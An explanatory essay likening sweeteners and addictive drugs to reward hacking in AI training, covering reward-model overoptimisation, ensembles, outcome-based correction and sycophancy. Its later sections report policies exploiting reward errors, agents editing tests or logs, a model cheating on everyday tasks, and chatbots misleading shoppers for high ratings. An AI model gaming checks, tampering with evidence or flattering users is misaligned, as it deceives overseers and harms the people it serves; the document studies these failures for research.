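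People's beliefs about a drink also matter. In Mainetto and colleagues' first scanning task, a picture showed participants how likely the next sip was to be sugary or diet lemonade. Participants identified the drink more accurately when they received the likelier one, and whether it was sugary or diet made no reliable difference to their accuracy. In the second task, the picture seemed to predict the drink with certainty, but it was wrong on half of the lemonade trials.

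Participants found diet lemonade more pleasant when they thought it was sugary, and sugary lemonade less pleasant when they thought it was diet. Together, the two effects came to about 14 points on a 100-point scale. The midbrain also responded more to diet lemonade when people expected sugar. Expectation made no detectable difference to the brain's response to sugary lemonade.

Mainetto and colleagues suggest that past flavour-nutrient learning has made people value sugar, so that believing a drink contains sugar gives it some of that value. This is plausible, and it means a label can make up for some of what a sweetener lacks. But each sip was less than a millilitre, and the experiment did not measure what people learned after swallowing a full drink, so it is unclear whether a false belief also slows the correction when the expected sugar fails to arrive. The midbrain result came from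 a small area in 23 people and needs repeating.

### Do sweeteners make people overeat?

The psychologists Susan Swithers and Terry Davidson proposed that non-caloric sweeteners do harm by making sweetness a worse predictor of energy. Sweeter foods, starting with breast milk, have usually supplied more energy. Animals learn this, and a sweet taste comes to trigger responses that prepare the body for food, such as the release of incretins, hormones that help control blood glucose. If sweetness often comes without energy, these responses should weaken. The body would then be less prepared for sugar, and the animal would be worse at regulating its blood glucose and food intake.

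Sweeteners could lower an animal's trust in sweetness without harming the animal. Suppose sugary drinks contain 100 kilocalories and diet drinks none, and an animal that cannot tell them apart drinks equal numbers of each. Its best estimate for the next drink is 50 kilocalories, so an animal that used to expect 100 is right to trust sweetness less. The claim that this lower estimate harms the animal, because it prepares too little for real sugar and then eats too much, requires separate evidence.

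*Short-Term Consumption of Sucralose with, but Not without, Carbohydrate* (Dalenberg, Patel and colleagues, 2020) describes the original evidence, a series of studies in rats. Some rats ate yoghurt sweetened only with sucrose, while others ate yoghurt that contained sucrose at some times and a non-caloric sweetener at others. The rats on the mixed diet gained more weight or had poorer control of blood glucose. Later work has not settled how general this effect is, and it is disputed even in rodents. The paper cites three reviews of the animal research, all published in 2016, that reached mutually exclusive conclusions.

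Dalenberg and colleagues tested the idea in 45 healthy adults who rarely used sweeteners. They randomly assigned each person to one of three drinks, to be consumed seven times over two weeks.

| Drink | Sweetened with | Energy (kcal) | Does energy follow the sweet taste? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetener | Sucralose | 0 | No |
| Sugar | Sucrose | 120 | Yes |
| Combination | Sucralose, with maltodextrin added | 120 | Yes |

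The sweetener group showed no significant change in its response to a glucose test or in its brain response to sweet taste, although it is the only group that should have changed if the problem is sweetness without energy. In the combination group, the amount of insulin released after drinking glucose rose by 37 to 40 percentage points more than in the other groups, which the team interprets as a loss of sensitivity to insulin. The people in this group whose insulin rose most also had the largest falls in their brain response to sugar. Sweetness ratings and preferred sugar concentration did not change in any group.

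The team concludes from its results that separating sweetness from energy does not cause the harm. It proposes that sucralose interferes with how the body handles carbohydrate when the two are consumed together. This could also explain the rat results, since the yoghurt contained both carbohydrate and sweetener.

The original experiment behind this proposal had no group that drank maltodextrin alone, because the researchers had meant the combination drink to be a control. The body breaks maltodextrin down into glucose, whereas half of sucrose is fructose, so the combination drink delivered about twice as much glucose as the sugar drink. Its effect could therefore have come from the maltodextrin alone.

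The team later recruited about 15 people to drink maltodextrin alone and found no significant change in their insulin response. The team says this rules out maltodextrin as the cause, but that claim is too strong, because these people were not part of the original random assignment and a real change may not reach significance in such a small group. The brain result is also weaker than it seems, because it depends on a correlation within one of the three groups. The average change in brain response did not differ reliably between them.

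A parallel trial in teenagers ended early after fasting insulin rose sharply in two of the three participants given the combination drink. That was a good reason to stop, but three people are too few to show how common the effect is.

The result for the sweetener group does not depend on the missing control. It counts against the idea that a few diet drinks quickly make people rely less on sweetness as a sign of energy. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of use. The participants could also eat ordinary sweet food throughout, which would have helped maintain the link between sweetness and energy.

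Evidence from habitual users is harder to interpret. *Amygdala response to sucrose consumption is inversely related to artificial sweetener use* (2012) reports that among 26 people who drank sugar solutions in a scanner, those who used more sweeteners had a smaller response in the amygdala. Sweeteners might have weakened the response, but people who respond less to sugar might also find it easier to switch to sweeteners. Cause and effect are also hard to separate for body weight. Sweetener use in the United States rose along with average weight, and Mattes and Popkin, in *Non-nutritive sweetener consumption in humans*, point out that either could have led to the other, or the two could have risen together by coincidence.

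Controlled trials avoid much of this problem because the researchers decide who gets the sweetener. Smeets and colleagues conclude from a summary of human evidence that drinks with non-caloric sweeteners have broadly the same effects as water on energy intake and weight. They also find no support for the idea that exposure to sweetness makes people want more sweet food. If sweeteners caused substantial overeating, people given diet drinks should eat more than people given water. A comparison with sugary drinks could hide a small increase in eating, because switching to diet drinks also removes the sugar's own calories.

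A sweetener could still harm health without changing how much people trust sweetness as a sign of nutrition. In *Disrupting the Gut–Brain Axis*, Coccurello (2025) argues that sweeteners can cause harm through gut microbes, drawing much of the evidence from rodents. In one human trial, 120 adults took one of four sweeteners daily for two weeks. Some people's control of blood glucose changed, particularly with saccharin and sucralose, and transferring their gut microbes to mice raised without microbes impaired the mice's glucose control. Coccurello also cites a study of more than 100,000 French adults, in which those who consumed more sweeteners had more heart disease and type 2 diabetes. That study adjusted for weight and diet quality but could not rule out other differences between the groups as the explanation.

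In 2023 the World Health Organization advised against using non-caloric sweeteners to control weight. According to Long and colleagues, it cited insufficient long-term benefit and possible harm. This advice is compatible with trials that find diet drinks equivalent to water, because a product can fail to help people lose weight without making them overeat. Some rat studies support the claim that sweeteners cause overeating, but controlled human trials provide little support for it. The concerns about blood glucose and gut microbes remain unresolved.

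### Drugs that act on dopamine directly

Sucralose tastes sweet, but it leaves the gut's ability to detect sugar intact. Many addictive drugs act later in the process, on the dopamine signals that the brain uses to update the value of recent experiences. John and colleagues describe this as hacking the brain's proxy for value. The drug makes the brain overvalue actions and cues that lead to more of the drug, whether or not it benefits the person.

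A small calculation shows why better evidence about the outcome may not be enough. Suppose a drug brings no real benefit, but its effect on dopamine adds 4 units to the reward prediction error:

error = 0 − value + 4.

The value rises until the error reaches zero, at a value of 4. If the person also notices a harmful effect worth −1, the value settles at 3. The evidence of harm has reached the learning system and lowered the value, but the drug still seems well worth taking. Sucralose adds nothing to the error, so the learned part of its value can fall to zero.

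John and colleagues explain that repeated drug use can make the dopamine system less sensitive, so that a person needs larger doses for the same effect. Other activities also come to seem less valuable, and people may neglect food, health and relationships. These errors in the value of the alternatives, which the calculation above left out, make the drug harder to give up.

Grove and colleagues showed, by stimulating the amygdala in mice, that changing dopamine is enough to create a false value. Drugs reach much more of the brain than this stimulation did, so the experiment only partly models their effects.

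People have other corrections besides those that dopamine provides. John and colleagues note that most people consciously restrain impulses to use drugs, and that laws and social pressure help them. They warn against treating addiction purely as a brain disease because that may draw attention away from changes to people's surroundings. They reinterpret existing research on addiction and do not report a new experiment.

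Some economists would object that addiction need not involve a failed proxy. John and colleagues discuss a 1988 argument by Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy that people who take drugs are acting on their preferences. If whatever people do reveals what they want, their behaviour can never depart from their goals. John and colleagues reply that this rules out the failure by assumption. Many people say they want to stop but cannot, which is good evidence that their behaviour and their goals can differ. But the objection correctly implies that nobody can call a proxy a failure without saying what its target is.

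### Is a diet drink a failure?

If sweet taste is meant to track energy, it clearly fails with diet drinks. Aspartame tastes about 200 times as sweet as sugar, so a drink needs very little of it and supplies almost no energy. But people who choose a diet drink usually want sweetness without the energy.

John and colleagues call this *proxy appropriation*, meaning that a proxy fails at one level of a system and something at a higher level uses the failure for its own goal. Sweet taste evolved to guide animals towards sugar, but a person with plenty of food can use a sweetener to enjoy the taste without the sugar. The incomplete correction described earlier is then an advantage, because if people's bodies fully corrected the value of sweetness, diet drinks would soon become no more appealing than water. Griffioen-Roose and colleagues similarly suggest, based on their experiment, that low-calorie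 drinks may help with weight control because people go on liking them.

Whether diet drinks work depends on the drinker's goal. They provide a sweet drink with fewer calories than cola, but someone who adds them to an otherwise unchanged diet hoping to lose weight probably won't, because the drinks don't remove any calories from it. And if sweeteners turn out to harm blood glucose control, a drinker who cares about health could get the taste they wanted and still be worse off.

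Companies can also exploit the gap between reward and nutrition. John and colleagues give the example of fast food, where disrupted signals between gut and brain help companies profit. Sacco (2024), in *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, argues more broadly that companies now engineer products to increase dopamine release, and that human reward systems are vulnerable because they evolved where resources were scarce. His commentary includes no measurements of particular foods, so it cannot show how much of their appeal comes from deliberate design. But even a company that knows nothing about dopamine will tend to find foods that people go on eating past the point where they benefit, if it keeps the recipes that sell best.

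A useful test of whose goal a product serves is whether people would still choose it if they understood how it separates reward from nutrition. The ingredients alone do not settle the question. Most buyers of diet drinks already know that the sweetness comes without sugar and buy them for that reason, although the drinks also make money and advertising may influence what drinkers think they want. Someone who keeps eating a snack after deciding to stop has less reason to welcome its design.

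Newer sweeteners may make the test harder to apply, because they are designed to act on more than the tongue's sweet receptor. In *A low-calorie rebaudioside D–glucose–sodium sweetener*, Nakamura, Takahashi and Ohkuri (2026), one of whom works for the drinks company Suntory, tested a mixture designed to engage the sugar transporter SGLT1 as well. In 28 adults who tasted it in a scanner, the mixture matched sucrose in pleasantness and in the brain responses it produced. It contains some glucose, so a sugar signal from it would be partly correct, but the signal could be too strong for the energy the mixture provides.

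The experiment tested responses to taste and did not show whether people would learn a lasting preference for the mixture, as mice do for sugar. If they did, someone trying to cut down on sugar might welcome the preference, but it would make sweet drinks harder to give up altogether.

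## When a second scorer improves a learned reward

Developers can add a second scorer to the reward model that trains a policy, much as a mouse has a gut signal as well as taste. The second scorer helps only to the extent that it misjudges different outputs than the reward model does.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

If developers optimise a policy against a reward model for long enough, the policy's outputs can get worse even as their scores keep rising. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*. Measuring it requires judging the quality of many outputs, which is expensive to do with people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised policies against a proxy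 and used the gold model to measure quality.

The team used two methods of optimisation. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. *Best-of-n* leaves the policy alone and has it write n answers to a prompt, from which the reward model picks the one with the highest score. With both methods the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-n the curve was close to

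gold score = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the policy would ordinarily write. (It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The number α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for instance, quality peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, and by d = 5 the whole gain has gone. For reinforcement learning the formula was d(α − β log d), which bends down more gradually.

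Larger reward models and more training data reduced overoptimisation. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy had about the same effect as stopping early. The gold model supplied both the training labels and the final measure of quality, so the experiment could not reveal that model's own errors.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score that a proxy could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons (1,000⁴). More comparisons of the same kind therefore help, but they soon become a poor way to improve the reward.

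Quality does not always fall under optimization. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found that gold scores levelled off during reinforcement learning, although between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers to each prompt. Quality rarely fell as selection became stricter, and every failure was in code generation. But selecting among 32 answers is mild pressure, and quality could still decline under stronger pressure.

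An imperfect scorer can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a scorer still ranks outputs correctly if it adds the same constant to every score. The damage comes from errors that favour particular outputs, because optimisation will find those outputs.

### What a second score adds

Suppose that the target values of a policy's outputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A scorer reports the target value plus an error, which also has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose too that both follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution and that the error is unrelated to the target. Among outputs with a given score, the expected target value is then

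score × target variance ÷ (target variance + error variance).

For outputs that score 4, this is 4 × 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 2, so on average half of a high score is error.

Now add a second scorer that is just as accurate, and average the two scores. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the error variance falls to 0.5. The expected target value of an output that averages 4 rises to 4 ÷ 1.5 = 2.67. Scorers with similar training will often make similar errors, though. For J scorers whose errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the averaged error as

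1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J.

With two scorers and a correlation of 0.9, this is 0.95. The expected target value is then 4 ÷ 1.95 = 2.05, so the second scorer adds almost nothing.

| Number of scorers | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2.29 | 2.05 |
| 10 | 3.64 | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| No limit | 4.00 | 2.67 | 2.11 |

Two scorers with independent errors do as well as an unlimited number whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives a similar limit on how accurate a combination of models can be.

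The table slightly overstates the benefit of averaging, because an average of 4 is harder to reach than a single score of 4. A fairer comparison uses outputs whose scores are equally rare under each method. Averaging then raises the expected target value from 2 to 2.31 if the errors are independent, but only to 2.03 if their correlation is 0.9.

### Extreme errors

In the Gaussian example, a higher score always means a higher expected target value, so the example cannot reproduce the fall that Gao and colleagues observed. They attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike the reward model's training data, such as answers much longer than any in that data.

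The distribution of the errors also matters. A *heavy-tailed* distribution produces extreme values much more often than a normal one. If a scorer's errors are heavy-tailed and the quality of outputs is not, an enormous score most likely comes from an enormous error. Gui and colleagues analyzed how the quality of the chosen output changes as selection gets stricter, assuming that quality has an upper limit and errors are independent of it. With Gaussian errors, quality approaches the limit. With Laplace errors, whose tails are somewhat heavier, it levels off above the average. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the average, the same as picking an output at random.

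Selecting the highest-scoring options can also do worse than picking at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that when errors have a heavier tail than the goal, score and goal can become negatively correlated among the highest scorers. They suggest that in such cases, choosing fewer than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive even if score and goal have an overall correlation of 0.99. Gaussian errors can also cause problems. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, best-of-n did worse than random choice when a scorer's Gaussian errors varied most for the worst outputs.

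Heavy-tailed errors also undermine the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high average score by very rarely producing outputs with enormous errors. The penalty stays close to zero because the policy almost always behaves as before. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that best-of-n can't raise scores this way with so little drift, at least if the tails are not too heavy. When Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. That makes extreme errors less of a concern, but their favourable result for light tails also requires errors to be independent of quality, which they doubt is true in practice.

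Averaging is a weak defence against an extreme error. If one scorer wrongly gives an output 100 and another correctly gives it 1, the average is still 50.5.

### Building and combining an ensemble

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models that score the same outputs. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) built one by training five copies of a single pretrained model on the same comparisons, varying only random details such as the order of the training data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) also tried pretraining each member from scratch, which takes more compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that take less compute, including one that gives a single model several scoring outputs and another that averages the parameters of several reward models.

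Developers commonly combine the scores by taking the mean, taking the minimum, or taking the mean minus a penalty that grows with disagreement. The invented scores below show how these methods differ. The penalty in this example is half the variance of the five scores.

| Output | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
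| Poor answer that one scorer overrates | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Poor answer that all five overrate | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 |

The mean ranks the answer that one scorer overrated above the good answer, while the minimum and the penalty rank it last. But the minimum and the penalty also put a good answer at a disadvantage if a single scorer underrates it. None of the three methods detects the answer that all five scorers overrated.

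Taking the minimum also works only if the scores share a scale. Training on preferences fixes only the differences between scores, so one reward model might rate every answer to a prompt ten points lower than the others, and the minimum would then always be that model's score. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a training term that pulls scores towards zero.

Coste and colleagues tested all three methods with a gold model, and in some runs mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human annotators. With best-of-n, the minimum and the disagreement penalty prevented overoptimisation even when choosing among 12,500 answers. The mean did not prevent it when the labels were noisy. With those labels, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over the average single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the disagreement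 penalty eliminated overoptimisation only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the starting policy. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times as large, which made the answers considerably worse.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models on human preferences, and the ensembles helped less. They used best-of-n to choose summaries of Reddit posts, then used a larger reward model to compare these with the starting policy's summaries. The chosen summaries won 90% of comparisons when the ensemble's members were pretrained separately, 87.3% when the members shared their pretraining, and 85.3% for the average single model. The choice between mean, minimum and penalty usually made little difference.

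The ensembles also failed in ways that all their members shared. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for general quality. Rewarding factual accuracy instead made them shorter and led them to leave out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid false statements.

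Random mislabelling, as in the experiment by Coste and colleagues, may affect each reward model in an ensemble somewhat differently, but every model will learn the same systematic patterns in human judgements. Models can also share errors from their training data. *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) reports wrong labels and low-quality answers in a widely used preference dataset, and any reward model that learns from it may pick up these faults.

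Disagreement among the members does not reveal such errors. Suppose five scorers all give an output a score of 4. Its quality might really be 4, or it might be 1 with all five overrating it by 3. The scores are the same either way, and Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can tell these cases apart without further assumptions. Someone has to measure quality in another way, such as by checking a fact or waiting for a later outcome.

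### Tests from 2026

More varied ensembles have not removed the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward for solving school mathematics problems was the average judgement of four language models from different families. Accuracy improved at first, then declined while the reward kept rising. Averaging made the reward smoother than a single judge's, but the policy still found wrong answers that received high average scores.

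Afrin and Shihab tested every combination of five scorers on problems of the same kind, using each combination to choose the best of 32 answers from a small model. The full group picked a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than the average single scorer, and it overstated the quality of its choices less. None of the more elaborate ways of weighting the scores reliably beat the plain mean. Only 3% of the model's answers were correct, so the test is weak evidence about stronger models.

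In another of their tests, averaging four scorers reduced error about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would. This figure may understate the benefit of averaging, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and any mistake by that judge looks like an error that all four scorers share.

Developers can also score each quality separately, using a list of criteria called a rubric. This might make it harder for a strength in one area to hide a fault in another, but the policy can still learn to satisfy the list without improving in other respects. In one experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical questions improved on a separate medical test until about step 240, when it scored 31.2%. Its test score then fell while its rubric score climbed to 72%. *Rubric Dropout* proposes randomly leaving out some criteria during training so that the policy cannot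 rely on a fixed list.

Written comments may help more than extra numerical scores. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) compares proxy reward models that learned only from a more expert model's scores with ones that also learned from its written comments. The scores-only models led to overoptimisation within 200 training steps every time, even after updates. The models that also used comments resisted overoptimisation better, perhaps because a comment can explain what is wrong with an answer.

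### More taste receptors or a different measurement

Training more reward models on the same judgements is like giving a mouse more taste receptors of the same type. Sucralose would activate all of them, so their agreement would not show that any sugar had arrived. The gut detects sugar separately, and sucralose does not trigger its signal. In the worked example, a second scorer that works like the gut's signal is one whose errors have a low correlation with the first scorer's errors.

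The comparison is too harsh on some ensembles, because reward models can differ in more than random details. The two that Wang, Du and colleagues compared were equally accurate, and neither checked facts, but they had different weaknesses. One rewarded confident details, and in at least 97% of tests, policies trained on it invented facts about things that do not exist. The other rewarded appearing diligent, and its policies deflected between 67% and 98% of factual questions. Combining the two might well have discouraged both habits, although a policy might then have learned to invent details while sounding diligent.

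Using models from different companies also helps somewhat. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which such mixtures failed together less often, but the gain in reliability was less than half what independent errors would have produced. Companies train on much of the same public text, so the fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that their errors differ. Developers would have to measure how much the errors overlap, and do so again whenever a model changes.

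Scorers that use other tools come closer to the gut's role. For example, running a program on test cases can reveal a fault that every model reading the code missed. But such checks are narrow. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of reward hacking that a checker that looks only at final answers will accept a lucky guess with invented reasoning. It may still be worth keeping a reward model that reads the reasoning alongside such a checker.

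## Correcting a learned reward with later outcomes

Many AI outputs besides computer programs have consequences that someone could check. For example, a customer might keep or return a laptop that a chatbot recommended, and a later scan might support or contradict a diagnosis that a model suggested. This evidence is the closest AI counterpart to the gut's nutrient signal because it comes from what happened after someone acted on the output.

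### How the loop works

The policy writes answers and the reward model scores them. The developer later checks what some of these answers led to. Where the outcomes disagree with the scores, the developer adds those cases to the reward model's training data and retrains the model. The policy then resumes training with the revised scores, and the developer checks the outcomes of a new batch of answers.

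Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1. By the usual formula, it predicts a 73% chance that people will prefer A. But users who follow A's advice run into trouble, while B's advice works, so the developer labels B as better. The reward model had given that label a 27% chance, and retraining shifts the scores to make it more likely. Retraining also shifts the scores of answers that resemble A and B, which the loop depends on because nobody can follow up every answer.

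The longer an outcome takes to arrive, the less it helps correct the learned reward. Training can change a policy in hours, but it may take years to find out whether a recommended degree course was a good choice. By then, the policy may no longer give that kind of answer. Developers could pause training until the outcomes arrive, but that is slow. They could instead use an earlier sign, such as whether the student finishes the first term, but that is another proxy for the outcome.

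Follow-up also costs money, so developers have to choose which answers to check. If one answer in a hundred exploits an error in the reward model, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing all such answers. Checking the highest-scoring answers should find them sooner, because optimisation favours answers that exploit errors, but it will miss good answers that the reward model scores too low. Checking a mixture of high-scoring and random answers therefore seems sensible, though no check can observe the outcome of advice that no one followed.

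Even a clear outcome doesn't show which part of an answer caused it. Suppose a long answer with an invented tax rule leads someone to fill in a form wrongly. Retraining could lower the scores of long answers, answers about tax or answers with invented rules, and only the last change would be right. Animals face the same credit-assignment problem when nutrients arrive after a taste. Pairs of answers that differ in only one respect make the cause clearer, but developers usually have to construct them.

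Outcomes also depend on luck. Suppose good advice works out 80% of the time and bad advice 40%, and the two are equally common. After one bad outcome, the chance that the advice was bad rises only from 50% to 75%, since 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This luck averages out over many similar answers, but a bias that all human raters share does not.

### Rating advice after seeing its consequences

Someone who rates a chatbot's advice immediately has to guess how well it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. If it falsely tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution, the customer expects a good purchase and gives a high rating. *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tried to remove the incentive to mislead by simulating what happens next and showing the evaluator the result before asking for a rating.

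Their main test was a simulated shop. Each customer had a requirement and could choose among three products, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the features but the customer had to ask about them. The team measured how well the customer really did:

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that did not meet the requirement
- for a suitable product, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid

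A customer who paid $1,500 when a suitable television cost $1,000 would therefore score 0.67.

A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated both the customers and the outcomes, and produced 10,000 comparisons. The team used these to train smaller models as chatbots. When the customer rated the conversation immediately, reinforcement learning raised satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the true score was −0.71. An average that low means that at least 71% of the customers bought something that did not meet their requirement. When the customer saw a simulated outcome before rating, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but the true score was 0.18.

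The team then tested two versions of another chatbot on 200 people. Each person received a shopping requirement and used one version. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Those who bought nothing received no new information.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
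| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The initial ratings hardly differed, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. However, the people were not spending their own money, and the chatbot's replies were written in advance. People in the study did better with the chatbot trained on simulated outcomes, but a language model had supplied all the feedback used to train it.

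RLHS works somewhat less well with a weaker simulator. When Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the 7-billion-parameter model they were training as the chatbot, the true score fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. They argue that even an inaccurate simulator helps because its mistakes do not depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by making a product sound better than it is.

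This argument covers only one kind of exploitation. A chatbot could still get a higher reward by steering customers towards products that the simulator always overrates. If the simulator wrongly assumed that every expensive laptop lasts ten years, for example, training would favour recommending expensive laptops. This problem had little chance to arise in the shop, because a product either had the required feature or did not. A simulator of medical or career advice would have to predict much less certain outcomes.

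The simulation must also look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues show that if an evaluator sees N steps of consequences, the error in comparing two policies is at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) ÷ (1 − γ),

where γ is again the factor by which each step of delay shrinks a reward. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9, the limit is 9 with no look ahead, about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.13 after 40. The total reward can be at most 10, so an immediate rating could miss almost everything that matters. The formula assumes that the consequences shown are accurate, and simulating more steps gives a simulator more chances to go wrong.

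### Updating the reward model during training

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that updates the reward model at every training step so it can keep up with the changing policy. The experiment used mathematics problems with known answers, so the team could check results immediately.

The policy wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the reward model scored each one by comparing it with the known answer. After the team used these scores to update the policy, a rule-based program called Math-Verify picked out a correct solution. A language model rewrote that solution to reach a wrong answer, and Math-Verify checked that the answer was wrong. The team then trained the reward model to score the original solution above the rewritten one.

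The team compared this method with training against the same reward model without updating it, and with using the rule-based program as the reward. They measured average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Fixed reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Rule-based program | 57.5% | 42.2% |
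| Reward model with updates | 58.0% | 42.7% |

Training with the fixed reward model made both policies much worse than they were before. With Qwen, the reward jumped close to its maximum around step 120 while test accuracy fell. With updates to the reward model, the reward stayed around half its maximum and accuracy kept improving.

The reward model judged 89% of solutions correctly on a standard test before the updates, and its accuracy stayed close to 90% throughout them, even though they made it much harder to exploit. A standard test probably contains few of the strange outputs that a policy finds when it searches for high scores, so developers should not take a good result on one as evidence that a reward model will stay reliable when a policy is optimised against it.

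Cooper creates wrong solutions by rewriting correct ones to include an error, whereas the loop described earlier looks for cases where the score and the outcome disagree. This avoids having to treat every solution that Math-Verify rejects as wrong, which would be unsafe because the program often fails to recognise a correct answer in an unusual format. In one test, 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct, but so were 28% of those it rejected. Rewriting also makes it easier to identify what made a solution wrong, since the two versions should differ mainly in the error, although the reward model might learn to recognise signs of rewriting instead of the error.

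The updated reward model beat the rule-based program by only about half a percentage point, so a developer with a good automatic checker could get almost all of the benefit by using the checker directly. Updates would be more useful where a checker covers only some of the policy's work and the reward model must score the rest, but Hong and colleagues did not test this. Their policies were also very small, and a stronger policy might find errors in the reward model faster than the updates remove them.

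Updating a reward model does not always help. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and develop the same blind spots. Cooper may have avoided this because its labels came from known answers, which neither the policy nor the reward model could change. If a developer took new labels from a judge with the same weaknesses as the reward model, retraining would reinforce those weaknesses.

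### Passing the tests without doing the task

Automatic verifiers such as program tests and answer checkers give quick, inexpensive evidence of an outcome, but a policy can satisfy them without doing the task. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts any list, but tests it on only three lists. A program that stores the three correct results will pass. Adding more tests makes this harder, especially if the policy can't see them.

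An AI agent that can edit files can also change the tests. Wang and colleagues group this with tampering with logs and choosing a camera angle that makes a robot seem to have succeeded. In each case the agent changes the evidence rather than the result. A reward model retrained on that evidence would learn to reward the tampering, so developers need to keep tests and records where the agent can't alter them.

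The AI security company Gray Swan ranked 20 models by how often they took a shortcut to a high score without completing an everyday task as intended. *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes* reports rates of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The gap shows that a capable model need not cheat often on such tasks, but not which training methods made the difference.

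### A thumbs-up is not an outcome

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

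Adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 0.5, while users rate the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The main signal rewards honesty as strongly as before, but if it and the ratings are weighted equally, training rewards flattery overall. OpenAI did not disclose the weights it gave each signal. It said that changes to memory and to how it used recent data may have contributed, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

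Most users rate an answer before they have acted on its advice, so the rating usually doesn't measure how the advice turned out, even though it comes after the answer. It is more like the shop customer's first rating than the second. In its first statement on the problem, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

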